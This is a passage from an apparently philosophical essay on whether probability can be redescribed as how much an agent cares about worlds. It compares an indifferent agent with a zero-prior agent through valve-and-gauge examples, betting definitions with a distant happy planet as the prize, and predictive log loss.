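| Right World, left path | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right World, right path | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |

The value of the left path rises from 0.25 before the turn to 0.97 after it, and the value of the right path rises from −0.25 to 0.29, so the traveller goes left in both cases. But after the turn, the traveller treats taking the left path as evidence of being in Right World, even though the path can't affect which world it is.

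The result shows that many combinations of probability and utility fit the same preferences, but it does not let us redescribe disbelief as indifference. If an event has probability zero, P and Q are both zero, so its arrow has no length, and turning the picture can't change that. For the indifferent agent, W's arrow has positive length.

This difference appears when the agents compare events as pieces of news. Let A be the event that the valve was closed and somebody will repair the gauge. For the indifferent agent, A has probability 0.05 and utility 5, and W has probability 0.1 and utility 0. The news "A or W" is worth (0.05 × 5 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.15 = 1.67 to that agent, less than the 5 that A alone is worth. The zero-prior agent values both "A" and "A or W" at 5, because it is sure that W is false. These comparisons again cover more than the agents' possible choices, because after noon nobody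 can offer either agent a choice about whether W is true.

Some readers of the post suspected that the result was only a mathematical trick. One preferred Jaynes's approach, which derives the rules of probability from conditions on consistent belief and introduces utility only afterwards. On that approach, an agent's credence in W doesn't depend on what the agent wants.

### Bets on a distant planet

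Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, tries to define probabilities by betting and finds that every version eventually fails. For example, someone offered a choice between $10 if hyperinflation happens and $1 if it doesn't might choose the $1 even if they thought hyperinflation quite likely, because $10 would buy very little if it happened. Making the prize a piece of chocolate to eat avoids this problem. In Matolcsi's cleanest version, the prize is a happy planet that appears far away, where nothing on Earth affects it.

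Even a happy planet fails as a prize for some questions. If we ask whether we live in a simulation, it is unclear whether the planet would appear inside or outside the simulation. If we ask how many alien civilizations there are, one more happy planet may be worth less in a universe that already has many. Matolcsi concludes that probabilities are useful for everyday matters such as rain, but that for stranger questions we should ask only which action is better.

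This problem arises with the indifferent agent even for an everyday question, such as whether a valve is open. The agent's utility is c in every W-world, with or without a happy planet, so it would value no prize there. Matolcsi thinks bets cover everything there is to say about probability, and he describes anticipating an event as betting your time on thinking about its consequences. By that standard, the indifferent agent does not anticipate an open valve, because thinking about the consequences would waste its time.

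A commenter replied that how likely something is and how to win bets on it are different ideas, even when they lead to the same numbers. Agents with very different goals can use the same probabilities because probabilities don't include utilities.

### Predicting without caring

The main objection to treating probability as a degree of caring is that we also use probabilities to predict. Suppose the valve was open and the first four gauges all show "open", with the same chance of tampering as before. The indifferent agent gave this sequence a probability of about 0.1, so its total log loss is 2.30 nats, compared with 9.21 for the zero-prior agent. The indifferent agent predicted much better, although it cares about W-worlds no more than the other agent does. How much an agent cares about a world can't be accurate or inaccurate in the way a credence can, because the gauges will show the same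 thing whatever the agent cares about.

A defender of the caring view could answer that accurate prediction is just one more thing an agent may want. The indifferent agent doesn't want it in W-worlds. If it were paid for a forecast of the first gauge under the same kind of formula as before, it would report about 0.01, the best figure if the valve was closed, even though its true credence is 0.109. An observer who pays for forecasts would therefore get the same poor ones from both agents.

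The indifferent agent can still use the better prediction if its concerns change. Suppose the engineer alters both agents after an "open" reading so that they value payments for forecasts equally in every world. If the indifferent agent uses our usual gauge and ignores the possibility of tampering, it will now report a credence of 0.917 in W, while the zero-prior agent will still report 0. If a tenth of all valves are open at noon and the engineer checks many of them, about 92% of those with an "open" reading will have been open. The change gave the indifferent agent no new information about valves, so it must have had that figure already. A decision theorist can't make this change to Mr Smith, though an engineer may be able to make it to a machine.
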